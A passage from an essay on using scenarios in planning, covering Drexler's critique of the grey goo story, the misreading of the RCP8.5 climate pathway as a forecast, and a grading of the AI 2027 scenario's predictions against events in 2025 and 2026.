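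His version gives a ministry much more to do than grey goo does. It can decide which products to allow, who may own a factory, and what to negotiate with other countries. Drexler did have a motive to play down the grey goo story, which threatened support for the technology he had spent his career on. His distinction also doesn't rule out someone deliberately building a runaway machine. But if he is right about how the factories would work, the grey goo scenario described the wrong danger, which is a worse fault than a wrong date. A government preparing for it could have spent years watching for escaped machines and still have had no rules about what people were allowed to print.

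### RCP8.5, a severe case that people read as a forecast

People misread a severe climate scenario called RCP8.5. It is the highest of four "representative concentration pathways", which climate scientists adopted around 2010 so that different research groups could run their climate models on the same assumptions about how greenhouse gases might build up by 2100. The number in each pathway's name is the extra heating in watts per square metre of the earth's surface. About nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions than RCP8.5.

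The pathways came without probabilities. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without climate policy, so many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the future that would arrive if governments did nothing more. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this reading in *Nature*. They noted that RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and that policies already in place pointed to roughly 3°C of warming, compared with 4 to 5°C under RCP8.5.

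In the same year Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1 per cent, and argued that it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. But a match over fifteen years gives little support to the figures for 2100, because most of the pathway's extra coal use comes later. The scientists who designed the next set of climate scenarios have since judged emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible and chosen a lower pathway as their severe case.

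Whether the misreading matters depends on what planners use the pathway for. An engineer can reasonably ask whether a bridge would survive the RCP8.5 climate, just as a bank regulator asks whether banks would survive a deep recession. But the severe case alone can't show what a project is worth on average. Suppose a sea wall would prevent $100 million of damage in the severe case and $20 million in a middling one. If the severe case has a 10 per cent chance and the middling one 90 per cent, the wall is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20, or $28 million. A town that treated the severe case as the expected one would value the wall at $100 million, and might overpay by spending $40 million on it.

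The wall might still be worth $40 million to a town that could not recover from the severe flood. In that case the council should say it is buying insurance against an unlikely disaster, so voters can decide whether they want it. The preparedness office could mislead people in the same way, even if it puts "severe" on the cover of its fast scenario. If every department builds its budget on that scenario, ministers will soon quote it as the government's forecast.

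### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* made enough predictions with dates that two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, could grade it. In February 2026 they compared it with what had happened in 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The story came out in April 2025 and put the jump from automated programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 to 33 months would become 32 to 51, moving the jump to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the revised figure from July 2026, it would fall between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

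The table adds later events to their grades for 2025. The share-price prediction comes from the story's text, which a forum user named Manuel reposted with a co-author's permission.

| Milestone | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
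| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among American companies |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
| Rise in share prices during 2026 | 30% | About 4% by 4 December (Nasdaq index) |

The choices made in grading a scenario can change the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75 per cent, and taking their median would have given 84 per cent. They chose the method with the lower result because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The score for one prediction also depended on what it was compared with. The length of programming tasks that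 AI could complete was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in their model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

Progress on that measure later seemed to fall well behind the forecast, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with 80 per cent success. October's leading models managed tasks of 3 to 4 hours, about five doublings short. The real gap may be smaller, because METR's tasks no longer measured the best models reliably.

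But the part of the story that matters most, AI speeding up AI research, ran ahead of the story. In the story, AI makes research on better algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's work at Anthropic that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the story. The 1.7 implies a larger speedup than the 1.9, because the 1.9 applies only to research on better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the story. If AI speeds up only that half, algorithmic research must be running at about 2.4 times its old speed, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7.

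Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company, which may not be typical.

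The story's date has therefore looked more or less accurate depending on when it was judged. Someone who graded the story in February 2026 would have called 2027 too early, but by November its authors again expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers during 2027. They originally wrote that the final stretch, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything, could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. The story gives that stretch about a year, so the range runs from about ten weeks to five years. Todd suggests a narrower range for the dates that heads of AI companies give: what they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

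Some of the story's details hardly matter to a planner. For example, it includes a 10,000-person protest in Washington in late 2026, but a government would prepare in much the same way if only 2,000 people marched.

The error about the leading company's lead matters far more. A government that had relied on a lead of 3 to 9 months and planned for that company to pause voluntarily would need a new plan, even if every date in the story were right.
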